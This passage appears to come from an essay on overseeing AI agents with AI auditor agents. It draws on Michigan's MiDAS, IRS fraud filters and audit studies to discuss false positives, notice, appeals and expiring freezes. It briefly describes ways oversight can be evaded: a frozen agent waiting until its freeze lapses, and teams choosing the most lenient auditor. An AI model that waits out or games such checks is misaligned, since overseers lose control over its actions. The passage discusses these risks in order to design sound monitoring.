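Michigan gave software a power much like that of an auditor agent. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. It compared claimants' records with their employers' records and, in many cases, issued a finding of fraud without anyone reading the file. The state then demanded repayment and heavy penalties, which it could take from people's wages and tax refunds. A state review later found that most of the automated findings were wrong.

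Poor notice to claimants made the errors worse. The system sent them questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer used, and could treat a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, and by then the deadline to appeal might have passed.

The errors came to light mainly because the people they harmed appealed and sued, which pushed the state to review its old findings. The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015, but Michigan's highest court was still deciding in 2022 whether claimants could sue the state for damages. Checking even a few dozen findings in the first month would probably have shown that the system was wrong most of the time.

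The US tax authority, the IRS, takes a milder step. When its filters mark a tax return as possible fraud, it holds the refund until it has checked the return or the taxpayer has confirmed their identity. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, has criticised these filters for years because they stop so many legitimate refunds. In several years, most of the returns they stopped were legitimate.

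The IRS's published "false-positive rate" is the share of stopped refunds that turn out to be legitimate, not the share of legitimate refunds that the filters stop. If the filters stop 200 of 10,000 refunds and 120 of those are legitimate, the published rate is 60%, although only about 1.2% of legitimate refunds are delayed. By the same measure, the firm's auditor has a false-positive rate of 86%, because 495 of its 575 daily freezes stop legitimate tasks. Two auditors' rates are comparable only if they have the same denominator.

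A high rate of this kind is easier to defend for a short hold than for an accusation of fraud. Waiting an extra week for a refund means some lost time, though this can be serious for a family that needs the money for rent, while someone wrongly accused of fraud may lose wages and have to pay a penalty. For the same reason, a person in the firm should confirm the auditor's finding before anyone ends the task, blames its owner or permanently shuts out the agent.

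### Notice, appeal and expiry

In Italy, the ministries could answer the Court's objections before it ruled. In Michigan, many claimants had no real chance to answer before the finding, and some had none before the penalty. An auditor agent can't always wait for an answer before freezing a task, but it can give notice immediately afterwards.

The notice has to go to a person, because a frozen agent can't read it or reply. The firm should name an owner for each task and tell that person which rule the auditor applied, which of the agent's actions it relied on and how to contest the freeze. If the owner doesn't respond, the firm should try someone else. The owner may just be on holiday, so silence isn't evidence of a violation.

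Someone who is neither the auditor nor a second copy of its model should decide the appeal, using the original record rather than the auditor's explanation.

Appeals make the auditor look more accurate than it is. If the owners of only one in ten wrongly frozen tasks appeal, and all of them succeed, the firm will reverse about 50 of its 575 daily freezes. A manager could conclude that 91% of the freezes were right, when the true figure is 14%. Owners may decide not to appeal because the task was small, they had already restarted it, or they assumed the auditor had a reason. The firm should therefore also review a random sample of uncontested freezes.

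An expiry date would limit the damage when reviewers fall behind. Suppose a firm has 575 freezes a day but only enough staff to review 300, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. Without an expiry date, the other 275 join a queue each day, and after 30 days 8,250 tasks will be waiting, about 7,100 of them innocent. If every freeze lapses after 24 hours unless a person renews it, no innocent task stays frozen for more than a day just because nobody has reviewed it.

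The drawback of letting freezes expire is that offending tasks resume too. If staff choose at random which freezes to review, the 275 that expire each day will include about 38 offending tasks and 237 innocent ones. Reviewing the most dangerous cases first would reduce the harm. The firm could also replace an expired freeze with a narrower restriction that lets the agent finish its work but not make new purchases or start sub-agents. An agent that knows when its freeze expires might wait until then, so the auditor should read the transcript again when the task resumes.

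An expiry date also makes the firm, which decides how many reviewers to hire, bear the consequences of hiring too few. With indefinite freezes, the people whose work has stopped bear them, and the firm may not notice. If Michigan had been required to return money automatically unless an official confirmed the fraud within a fixed period, it would have had to look at its cases much earlier. But some real fraudsters would have kept their money, and states with few staff might have confirmed cases without reading them. A time limit therefore needs back-checks on the human reviewers too.

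### What carries over to AI auditors

The auditors in Gujarat wanted to be hired again, earn the higher fee and keep their certification. An AI auditor has no career, so although telling it that its operator will replace it if it makes mistakes may change its answers somewhat, the threat shouldn't be expected to work as it does on a person with a business to protect. A contract could still give the company that supplies the auditor a reason to train it for accuracy, by paying the company more when back-checks and planted violations confirm the auditor's verdicts.

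Random back-checks should still work on AI auditors, though perhaps mainly because the firm can use the results to correct or replace the model. In Gujarat, they probably changed behaviour partly because human auditors feared them, and that deterrent does not apply to a deployed model.

Separating the auditor from the audited party should also help when the auditor is an AI agent, even one with no interests of its own. Suppose a team can choose among five AI auditors that catch between 70% and 90% of violations. If it keeps the one that freezes its tasks least often, it will tend to choose the one that catches 70%, and the firm will miss 30 violations a day instead of the 20 it would miss with an average auditor. The same thing happens if the team keeps changing a single auditor's instructions until freezes become rare. Neither case requires an auditor to take a bribe or hope for future business.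 Gujarat's remedy of outside assignment and central payment prevents this kind of selection, and the firm can apply it by letting people who don't answer for the agents' results choose the auditor, its instructions and its threshold.

Olken's result is much weaker evidence about deterring AI agents than about deterring people. The officials on Java had to go on living among the people who would hear the auditors' findings, while an agent may have nothing to lose once its task is over.

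An AI auditor's errors can also spread further than a human team's. An audit team in Gujarat could take on at most 15 factories a year, so a careless team could mislead the regulator only about those. MiDAS applied the same faulty logic across a whole state, and an AI auditor that reads all 10,000 of the firm's tasks could repeat one mistake in every task of a certain type. A steady rate of back-checks can be enough for human auditors, but the firm should do far more of them whenever an AI auditor's model or instructions change, and let the new version only recommend freezes until people have checked enough of its verdicts.
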